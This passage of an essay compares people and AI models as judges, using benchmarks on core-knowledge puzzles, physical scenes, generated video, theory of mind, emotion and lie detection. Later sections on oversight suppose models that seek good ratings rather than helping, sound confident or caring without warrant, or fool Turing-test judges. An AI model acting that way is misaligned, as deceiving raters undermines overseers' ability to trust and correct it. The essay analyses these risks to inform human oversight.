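The most direct comparison of people and models on core knowledge comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest test, a set of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers used only ideas they count as core knowledge, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

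A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, it earns

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, and later levels count for more. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 per cent. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people had finished all of it.

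The "human score" is therefore 100 per cent by definition. In *momom2's Shortform*, a critical post, momom2 compares this to choosing a statistical test for the result it will give. This definition matters because a typical person would score well below 100 per cent. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, all ten people who tried one of the public games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and those games are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

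Even so, models made almost no progress when the test came out in March 2026. Their scores have since risen quickly, as the table shows. The figures come from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the standard scores from October onwards, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
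| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The human lead disappeared in a little over five months with the adapter, but some of it remained in November under standard conditions. It is hard to say which comparison with people is fairer, since human players also remember what they were just thinking.

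The set-up was already in dispute in July. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two similar settings and got 38.3 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the two models had probably played different games. The title of OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* implies that Sol started at about 13 per cent, which was its score on the easier public games. Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to all customers and not designed for the test.

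Before September, high scores generally needed more human help than that. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had built around it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99 per cent on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) by having models first divide the grid into objects, then write the rules as a program and test them against what happened. People supplied the instruction to look for objects, which is a piece of core knowledge.

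GPT-6 Astra did much of this without such instructions. As it played, it invented an algebraic shorthand to keep track of objects and their coordinates. At its highest effort setting, with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. Cheaper systems have advanced too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 per cent on the public competition leaderboard with an open-source model running offline on a single graphics card, though that system was built for the competition.

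These results make it hard to argue that models can't use core knowledge in unfamiliar situations. They don't show that models hold this knowledge in the same form as people, or that they acquired it without human help. The people who wrote the models' training text take solid objects for granted, and some models have probably trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a Gemini 3 model that used the colour code of the earlier ARC tests in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the code. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. For example, a rater judging whether an agent overstepped its instructions has no clear win or loss to check against.

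### Does it matter that a prior evolved?

An evolved prior is valuable to a developer partly because it doesn't come from the model's training data. An AI judge and the model it rates may have learned from much the same data, and so may share the same blind spots. People's sense that objects don't vanish evolved long before that data existed, and training the model won't change it. If the data has taught both models something false about hidden objects, a human rater might notice.

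The separation is incomplete, because models also pick up human mistakes from their training data. It is also harder to defend for morals than for objects, because the evidence for inborn moral priors is weak and much of what a rater believes about morality comes from the same culture that produced the training text.

If priors are part of human nature, all raters also share the faults of those priors. Kinzler and Spelke proposed a fifth system that would help infants identify members of their own social group and guide how they treat outsiders. A preference for one's own group could have served our ancestors well and still be a bad basis for deciding how an AI system should treat strangers. A developer can hope to expose a bias that comes from one culture by recruiting raters from several. This wouldn't expose an evolved bias, because all the raters would share it, and their agreement would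 make it look like the right answer.

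## Who judges physical events better?

If evolved priors make people better judges than models anywhere, it should be with physical events, because the evidence for inborn expectations is strongest for objects. ARC-AGI-3 has shown that models can reason about solid objects on a grid of coloured cells. Photographs and videos are harder because a viewer must identify the objects and judge their distance before reasoning about them.

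### Questions about everyday scenes

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests people and 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. One photograph shows a Walmart storefront and a stop sign, and the question is whether the T in "WAL-MART" would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. Other questions ask whether a car would fit between two parked ones, what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming the same way, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. The photograph or clip never shows the answer outright, but any attentive adult should be able to work it out without special knowledge. People and models answer in their own words, and an answer has to meet every requirement the question's writer set, which is only one for most questions.

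Twenty people split the questions among them and got 93.1 per cent right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, got 53.6 per cent, and most models scored below 40 per cent.

| Kind of question | Number | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came before, what comes next and why | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 9.5% |
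| Space, fit and hidden objects | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 5.5% |
| What people think, and their roles | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 4.8% |
| Patterns and consequences of a change | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 6.5% |
| All | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 6.6% |

The last column comes from a control in which GPT-6 Astra answered the questions without the pictures. Most of its few correct answers were lucky guesses between two options, such as whether a rower had passed in front of a boat or behind it. It got only four questions right on all three attempts, so the wording alone doesn't give the answers away.

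Social questions were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models. The models averaged 24.4 per cent on them and 34.1 per cent on the other questions. People also found them slightly harder. Guo and colleagues treat the questions about what somebody thinks or feels as a measure of agreement with their annotators, not of what the people in the pictures actually thought or felt.

### What the models get wrong

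Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 per cent, the answering model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or the way a person was facing. In 41 per cent, it had missed or misread something that the scene only implied. Only 5 per cent came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. These percentages are rough, because Claude Opus 5 saw only the question, the reference label and the wrong answer, not the picture. But they fit the published examples. In one, GPT-6 Astra applied the right physics but misread the layout, answering that the T would hit the stop sign because the two lined up in the photograph.

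Much of the human lead therefore comes from recovering a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture rather than from knowing how things fall. That ability may owe a lot to evolution too, but people have also had a lifetime of practice walking around real objects and reaching for them.

Different models often make the same mistakes. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically about 80 per cent of them did so for the same reason. A vote among several AI judges would not remove this systematic error.

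Giving models more chances to look reduces some of these mistakes. On 388 of the questions, Guo and colleagues ran models inside software that let them crop, enlarge and resample the pictures. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4 to 59.3. The models found more small details and misidentified fewer people. But they mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space almost as often as before, with 101 such errors compared with 102.

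In one of these cases, which asked where a light bulb hanging above a bald man would land if it fell, extra effort led to a worse answer. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on all three attempts that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it enlarged the bulb and the man's head, measured their positions in pixels, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It had noted that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him, but dismissed the possibility.

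### Whose answers count as correct?

The annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions whose answers were plainly visible and questions they could not all agree on. Requiring agreement raises the human score, much as the choice of baseline does in ARC-AGI-3. Because scenes that people disagree about were left out, the human score of 93.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often people are right about physical scenes in general. The filter doesn't explain why models scored so low, though, because none of the rules for keeping a question depended on how models answered it.

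A deeper problem is that the reference labels are themselves human conclusions. Nobody knocked the T off the storefront to check the answer. Another question asks whether two more volumes would fit on a bookshelf. GPT-6 Astra answered no. The reference answer is that they would fit if someone pushed the other books together, but nobody tried it. If reviewers shared an illusion about depth, a model that saw the scene correctly would be marked wrong, and several models that gave the same correct answer would appear to share a blind spot. Such cases are probably rare among questions that people find this easy, but a benchmark with a human answer key can't detect them.

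Using an AI judge for grading is less worrying. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with the human-written requirements, without seeing the picture. When Guo and colleagues regraded five models with judges from three companies, all three judges agreed on 95 per cent of answers and ranked the models in the same order. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable favouritism towards its own answers. It had answered only 30.5 per cent of the questions correctly itself, so a model can reliably apply a human answer key to questions it mostly can't answer.

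The gap is also closing. Claude Opus scores rose from 23.5 per cent with version 4.8 to 30.5 with version 5 and 44.6 with version 5.5. OpenAI's Sol models rose from 30.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 to 46.6 with GPT-6.1. The 25 models don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which later did very well on ARC-AGI-3. A lead of 40 points is large, but a developer should not count on it lasting.

### Possible and impossible events

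A simulator can supply an answer key that doesn't depend on human opinion. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used one to make the 1,416 short videos in *IntPhys 2*, in which objects obey or break four basic principles. The principles are that objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. The design is based on violation-of-expectation experiments, which measure how long infants look at events.

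The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight or changes direction. Continuing straight is possible only when the path is clear, and changing direction is possible only when the bricks are there. Each movement therefore appears in one possible video and one impossible video, so a model can't succeed by learning that one movement looks odd. During part of each video, something blocks the view or the camera turns away, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

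Three people rated each video for plausibility, and their majority verdict was right 96.4 per cent of the time on the main set and 92.4 per cent on a harder set whose answers Bordes and colleagues kept private. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent on the main set and 56.4 per cent on the harder one, while guessing would score 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models that answer in words, scored 55.6 and 56.1 per cent. The researchers used each model's best settings on the main set, which favoured the models.

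These models are from 2025, so the scores can't show how well today's would do. They do show that people once had a very large advantage on events where a simulator, rather than a panel of reviewers, determined what was possible.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has picked up the relevant information. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested similar models on IntPhys 2 and on GRASP, an earlier collection of simulated videos with simpler scenes. People get about 80 per cent of the GRASP physics videos right, and none of the models averaged more than 54 per cent. The researchers then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. On GRASP, the classifiers could often tell possible from impossible events using activity in the part of a model that processes images, but the part that produces words did not use this information well. On IntPhys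 2, the classifiers could not tell them apart using activity from either part.

### Rating generated video

Rating another model's output is a different task from answering a quiz. Video generators provide a good test of the rating task because they make convincing clips in which cups float and hands pass through tables. These mistakes matter, since developers want to use such clips to train robots and plan the robots' actions.

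How well models judge physical events depends heavily on the wording of the question. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 439 robot clips and compared them with the verdicts of ten open-weight models. It measured the chance that a judge would score a plausible clip above an implausible one, where 0.5 is guessing. When asked simply whether a clip was physically plausible, many of the models did little better than guessing. Eight of the ten improved when they were asked about particular errors, such as objects vanishing, floating or moving without contact, and told to ignore whether the robot had completed its task. Qwen3-VL-32B went from 0.55 to 0.75 on ordinary clips, and InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71.

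An AI judge that fails with a vague question may therefore do much better with a specific one. But people had to know which errors to list, so some of the improvement came from human expectations about objects, written into the prompt. Agreement was still modest, reaching 0.72 for plausibility with the full system, which combined all ten models with measurements of motion in the clips. On clips with an unusual hidden property, researchers could do about as well by giving each clip its generator's average rating, without looking at the clip.

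Both human and model judges had trouble with hidden properties. In some clips, the prompt described a property that the first frame didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. Human annotators rated 47 of these clips as plausible, but found that 34 of the 47 ignored the stated property. The tea, for example, often poured like water. A rater asked only whether the clips looked right would have approved them. The annotators caught the mistakes because Milkey and colleagues asked a separate question about the property. On that question, Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 0.57, even though it was the best of the ten models at judging plausibility.

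Agreement with people on one question also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared interactive video generators with a physics simulation in Unity, a game engine, by giving both the same actions. Its AI judge agreed closely with people on whether the scene matched its description, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). That result supports using an AI judge to check whether the right car is on the right road, but not whether the car moves properly.

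For the physics, Hu and colleagues relied mainly on the simulator. In one scene, a ball rolls into a beam, which topples and sets off a row of dominoes. An AI judge found the complete chain of events in only three of 15 videos from Google's Project Genie, although it could usually explain each individual step. It found the complete chain in 13 of the simulator's 15 runs, wrongly rejecting the other two.

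Measurement revealed faults that a viewer might easily miss. One generator, Waypoint-1.5, produced the smoothest shadows of the six systems, but shadows from different objects implied sun positions about 98 degrees apart. In a billiards scene, two generators kept the ball within a metre of its correct final position, yet their errors in momentum and energy were about five times the simulator's own measurement error. A viewer might judge the ball's path correctly but miss the error in its energy.

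For some properties, a developer may not need a person or an AI judge. A robot's arm can't change length, and the manufacturer knows how long it is. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, used such facts to check generated videos for arms that stretched or moved with impossible jerks. Their program's agreement with human labels was 25.8 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest AI judges. This shows that a check based on simple physical facts can be more reliable than a large model's judgment. It doesn't show that such a check is better than people, because human labels were the standard. The method also needs a known robot, so it wouldn't work for a clip of a stranger's kitchen.

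### Where human intuition goes wrong

People make systematic errors about motion too. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues showed students drawings of a curved tube lying flat, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball shot through it. Many drew the ball continuing to curve after it left the tube. It would travel in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube.

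McCloskey and colleagues found a similar mistake about falling. Many people think that an object dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, when it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. When McCloskey asked students to drop a ball on a target as they walked past, many released it directly above the target and overshot. The researchers traced the belief to how such events look, since the object seems to drop straight down relative to the person who was carrying it. A lifetime of watching things fall can therefore teach many people the same wrong rule, which a majority vote would then confirm.

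Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in 2013, in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, that people judge physical scenes by running rough simulations in their heads, a little like a game engine. Someone who sees a tower of blocks forms an estimate of where each block is. The mind then plays the scene forward a few times from slightly different starting positions and notes how often the tower falls. In simplified form,

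$$P(\text{person expects a fall}) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(s + \varepsilon_i)$$

where $s$ is the real arrangement of the blocks, $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in the perceived positions on run $i$, $k$ is the number of runs, and $f$ is 1 if the simulated tower falls and 0 if it stands.

This account predicts that people's errors should cluster around objects that are nearly out of balance, and should grow when many uncertain steps follow one another. Suppose a tower has five joints, each of which would give way if the block above it sat one centimetre further out, and a viewer's errors about each position have a standard deviation of two centimetres (the numbers are invented). Each joint gives way in about 31 per cent of the viewer's simulations. If the errors are independent, at least one joint gives way in about 84 per cent, so the viewer will confidently expect the stable tower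 to fall. Most people should make the same mistake about the same tower. Battaglia and colleagues found that people's judgments followed the noisy simulation more closely than a simulation with perfect information.

The account explains the curved tube less easily. A noisy but basically correct simulation would scatter its guesses around the straight path, not bend them all one way. Perhaps people who draw a path on paper rely on a mistaken belief about motion instead of running the simulation. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson found evidence for this in 1985. People who watched animations of a ball leaving the tube mostly recognised the straight path as the natural one, but people shown still drawings did much worse.

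If that is right, people judge an event better when they see it than when someone describes it or asks them to predict it. Raters would therefore have this advantage when watching a video of a robot, but not when reading its written plan.

Human intuition also doesn't extend to scales that people never deal with. A bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest in less than the width of an atom, because drag far outweighs inertia at that size. If a spacecraft speeds up to catch another one ahead of it in the same orbit, it rises into a higher orbit and falls behind. Both events would look wrong to most people. Neither our ancestors nor today's raters have had any practice with them, so a simulation or an equation should count for more than human approval in such cases.

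### Does a model trained on human ratings inherit the advantage?

The evidence favours people most clearly when they can see ordinary-sized objects in an everyday setting and must judge depth, fit, reach or what has happened to a hidden object. It doesn't favour them on exact quantities or unfamiliar scales. Even where people judge better, they can't watch every clip a generator produces, so developers would like to train a reward model on human ratings.

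*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for robot videos. Four annotators with robotics experience judged about 2,000 generated clips on seven yes-or-no criteria, which gave over 12,000 usable ratings. GPT-6 Astra explained the faults they found, and annotators checked the explanations. The researchers then trained a fairly small open model on the ratings and explanations, and compared it with general models on 1,400 held-out ratings. The table gives the percentage of ratings each model matched.

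| Criterion | Trained on human ratings | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't appear, vanish or change identity | 75.8% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Shapes and materials behave properly | 76.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% |
| Joints and connections hold | 79.3% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Nothing passes through anything else | 78.8% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| Objects respond to contact as they should | 69.5% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
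| Support and motion are realistic | 65.8% | 69.0% | 60.8% |
| The robot follows its instruction | 69.8% | 67.7% | 70.7% |
| All | 73.7% | 71.1% | 66.8% |

The trained model came first overall, narrowly ahead of Gemini. A judge that never reported a fault would have matched 56.4 per cent of the ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 48.1 per cent, mainly because Chu and colleagues' program couldn't read the format of a quarter of its responses, and they counted those as wrong.

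The trained model did not beat Gemini on contact or on support and motion. These criteria cover events like a cup rising without a proper grip or a drawer sliding open by itself, similar to those infant researchers use to test core knowledge. If human ratings passed on people's sense of how objects behave, we might expect the largest gains on these criteria.

The result also depended on how the researchers used the ratings in training. They counted mistakes on faulty criteria twice as heavily because the model tended to overlook subtle faults. When they weighted all mistakes equally, a model trained on the same ratings matched only 66.8 per cent, no better than GPT-6 Astra.

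Chu and colleagues next tested whether the training would carry over to videos from generators that the model had not seen. The trained model agreed with annotators about which of two clips was better in 38 of 50 pairs, while the best rival agreed in 28. For familiar generators, the trained model had agreed in 39 of 50. The result is encouraging, but with only 50 pairs, the trained model's true rate of agreement on new generators could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 86 per cent. The rivals were all other reward models, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would have done as well. The new videos were also only modestly different, because they still showed robots doing household and laboratory tasks.

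The human ratings improved the model but didn't make it a substitute for the annotators. It disagreed with about one in four of their ratings, and like any reward model, it still uses its own prior to extend their judgments to new clips. It may also have learned the habits of these four annotators, which the test wouldn't reveal because the held-back ratings came from the same group.

The IntPhys 2 videos would allow a stricter test, because a simulator determined which of them are possible and people get about 96 per cent right. If training on ratings of robot clips made a model much better at judging those videos, the model would have learned something general about objects. If its score barely changed, it would have learned mainly which faults a few people noticed in a particular set of clips.

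## Who reads people better, and does that help in judging AI?

Judging an AI system's answer is partly a social task. A rater has to work out what the user wanted, how the answer will affect them, and sometimes whether the system is being honest. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". Apart from reasoning about solid objects, this is the ability evolution is most likely to have given people.

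### What someone believes

The usual test is a false-belief story. In one version, John puts his cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants the cat. He didn't see Mark move it, so he will look in the basket. To get this right, a reader has to distinguish where the cat is from where John thinks it is. The answer follows from the story, so the test doesn't need a panel of judges to supply a reference label.

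Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that the best models of the time passed theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a 98 per cent probability that John would think the cat was still in the basket. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the stories. When the containers were transparent, John could see the cat as soon as he walked in, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 94 per cent probability that he would think it was where he had left it. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, it gave the basket 99 per cent, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman thought such failures should outweigh a long run of successes, just as someone who knows that 5 × 5 is 25 but can't begin on 213 × 261 has memorised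 some answers without learning to multiply.

He assumed that people would cope with the changes. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave similar altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations.

In their main comparison, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about things like lies and misunderstandings, and worse only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it was right every time. Llama 2, a weaker model, beat people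 on the original question about what the character knew, possibly because it tended to assume that characters didn't know things, and the correct answer was always that they didn't. An AI judge's score can therefore depend on how readily it commits to an answer as well as on what it has understood.

Those models are now old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer ones on new stories with Ullman's kinds of change, so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on ten of 14 questions and none on the other four. In all four, a character could see where the object was. GPT-5 got half marks on two of these, and every other model failed all four. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude treated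 this as a classic false-belief test and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view. The researchers didn't give these questions to people, and after Strachan and colleagues' result we can't assume that people would have passed.

Models have more trouble with longer stories, but much of it seems to come from losing track of events. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had models translate each story into a list of actions. A simple program then worked out where everyone was and what each of them had seen or heard, and the model answered from that record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 69.4 to 90.9 per cent on questions about what people in a home believe and want, compared with 82.5 for humans. On scenes with several characters, it rose from 58.6 to 88.6, compared with 93.5 for humans. The researchers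 wrote the program's rules, so the models had human help.

GPT-4o still made some mistakes about minds. Yi and colleagues looked at 40 questions that it got wrong even with the program, and in 27 of them the record of events was correct. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, but the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

### Watching people and playing against them

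On video, people have a much larger lead. They correctly answered almost twice as many of Guo and colleagues' social questions as GPT-6 Astra did. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan and Zhou, 2025) tested understanding of characters who helped or obstructed each other while making things in a virtual world. Models from 2025 trailed people by 26.4 points when judging from a complete video, and by 40.1 points when judging from a character's viewpoint as events happened.

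Both comparisons use human answer keys, which, as with the physical questions, can't reveal a mistake that most people share. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) avoids this problem by using animated figures whose goals and relationships are known from how the animations were generated. Its 200 participants identified the figures' relationships correctly 89 per cent of the time and their goals 78 per cent of the time, so people do read behaviour well by an independent standard. But they agreed closely with one another while getting more than one goal in five wrong, so their agreement would not have made a reliable answer key.

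Watching a scene is still different from taking part in one. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) points out that in a conversation, a model has to keep up with a partner whose state of mind changes in response to what the model says. Models that correctly describe another person's beliefs don't always act on that understanding, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

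Games can test this without reference labels, because the score is the number of points won. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting the employer, who is also trying to predict the employee. GPT-5 did about as well as 67 human players. GPT-4.1 did much worse until the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than 184 people.

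However, the opponent in both games was a program that the human players believed was a person. The games measure how well a player anticipates an opponent that adapts, without the face, tone of voice or shared history that people might have used against a human opponent.

### What someone feels

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro found in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) that six models averaged 81 per cent on five standard tests of emotional intelligence. People averaged 56 per cent in the studies that first validated the tests. Such tests describe situations in a few lines and have fixed answers chosen by their designers, so they reward knowing what a typical person would feel.

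Judging what a particular person felt is harder. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed. Strangers and five models from 2024 then labelled the same posts, with the writers' own labels serving as the reference.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of chosen emotions that the author had also chosen | Share of the author's emotions found | Combined score (F1) |
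|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers of the author's age group, sex and race | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Strangers who differed on at least two of these | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

The models did better overall because they found more of the authors' emotions. The emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by strangers similar to the author. Neither the models nor the people did well, and the similar strangers matched or beat the models at identifying grief, sadness and curiosity.

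Models can also estimate what viewers will feel. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compared Gemini's estimates for 550 clips with viewers' ratings. The estimates matched the ratings well above chance, but Gemini had difficulty with clips whose emotional effect depended on context.

People therefore lead most clearly on video, and models have an advantage on short texts. But the video tests with the largest human lead also take their correct answers from human annotators, while Li and colleagues asked the person who had the feelings. We can't tell from these studies how much of the difference comes from the medium and how much from who supplied the correct answers. Most oversight of language models involves text, where the human lead is smaller or absent.

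### Can people tell when someone is lying?

A rater looking for deception needs to recognise it, and people are bad at that. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies. The experimenters knew who was lying, so the correct answers did not depend on human consensus.

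Suppose one statement in 20 is a lie. Judges with these rates would call 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truths lies. When such a judge calls a statement a lie, the probability that it is one is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.47}{0.05 \times 0.47 + 0.95 \times 0.39} \approx 0.06$$

The judge's suspicion has raised the probability from 5 per cent to about 6.

Majority voting could make this worse, because each judge is more likely than not to believe a lie. If 101 judges each had a 47 per cent chance of spotting a given lie and made their mistakes independently, a majority would spot it only about 27 per cent of the time. Lies would still get more suspicious votes than truths, but a developer would need examples of known lies to decide how many suspicious votes should count as a warning.

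People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few useful signs away. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two impressions. It concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

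That association is a poor guide for AI oversight. A capable language model almost never sounds incompetent, whether its answer is true or false, so the sign that most reliably makes people suspicious will usually be missing.

Raters of AI systems have some advantages over the judges in these experiments, since they can reread a transcript, take their time and look things up. If an agent claims to have run a test, they can check the log for it. This works much better than judging whether the agent sounds sincere, but it relies on records rather than any evolved ability to read people.

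### Do the cues mean the same thing in a model?

Our ancestors spoke only with other humans, so their social expectations formed around human minds, in which warmth often went with goodwill and a confident tone often went with knowledge. Those expectations are less reliable for an AI system than for a stranger from another culture, because training can produce warmth and a confident tone without the goodwill and knowledge that usually lie behind them.

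In a Turing test, a judge holds a short conversation and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen ran five-minute tests with GPT-4 and reported the result in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a model side by side. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a certain kind of person, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it much less often. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats the test as a measure of deception as well as intelligence, since a model that passes has made a judge believe something false even though the judge was looking for a machine.

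The judges used everything they knew about how people talk and still couldn't tell a person from a model. Someone who rates AI answers knows that a model wrote them, so they won't mistake it for a person. But there is no obvious reason why knowing how people talk should let them tell a model that is trying to help from one that is only trying to get a good rating.

When a person writes something kind, we can often infer that they mean well. The same inference is much weaker for a model, because a model can produce caring language for any post. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. People with a background in psychology wrote some of the replies, and three models wrote the others. Readers gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. If the ratings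 measure how comforting the text is, the readers may well be right, but the ratings are very weak evidence of how much a model cares.

How a system is presented can also change what people see in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), some participants first watched a video that described language models as companions. They attributed more mental capacities to the models than other participants did, including capacities the video hadn't mentioned, and rated them as more human-like. Marketing an assistant as a friend may therefore affect how raters judge it.

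In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people overestimated how often a model's answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. A cue changes the odds that an answer is right by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{sounds certain} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sounds certain} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

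Suppose a human adviser sounds certain 80 per cent of the time when right and 40 per cent of the time when wrong (the numbers are invented). The adviser is twice as likely to sound certain when right, so a listener who was 50 per cent confident in an answer should move to 67 per cent if the adviser sounds certain. If a model sounds certain 95 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, its tone is not evidence either way and the listener should stay at 50 per cent. A rater who treats the model like the adviser will be too confident in every answer that sounds certain. Other raters will make the same mistake, because they also learned what certainty means from listening to people.

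A particular model's confidence might still be informative, but a rater can find out only by checking its answers against the facts, and will have to check again when the developer releases a new version.

### How will the answer affect the person who gets it?

A good reply to these objections is that the reader is a person even if the writer is a machine, so social expectations formed around people should still apply to the reader. A rater can be quite wrong about what a model is doing and still see that its answer would humiliate someone.

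*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with AI models on subjects such as money, friends and politics. They recorded changes in their mood, described how the model behaved at each turn and how they would have liked it to behave, and wrote their own ideal reply. They then compared this reply with the model's original and with a second attempt the model made after seeing their preferences. The reference labels therefore came from the person the replies were meant for.

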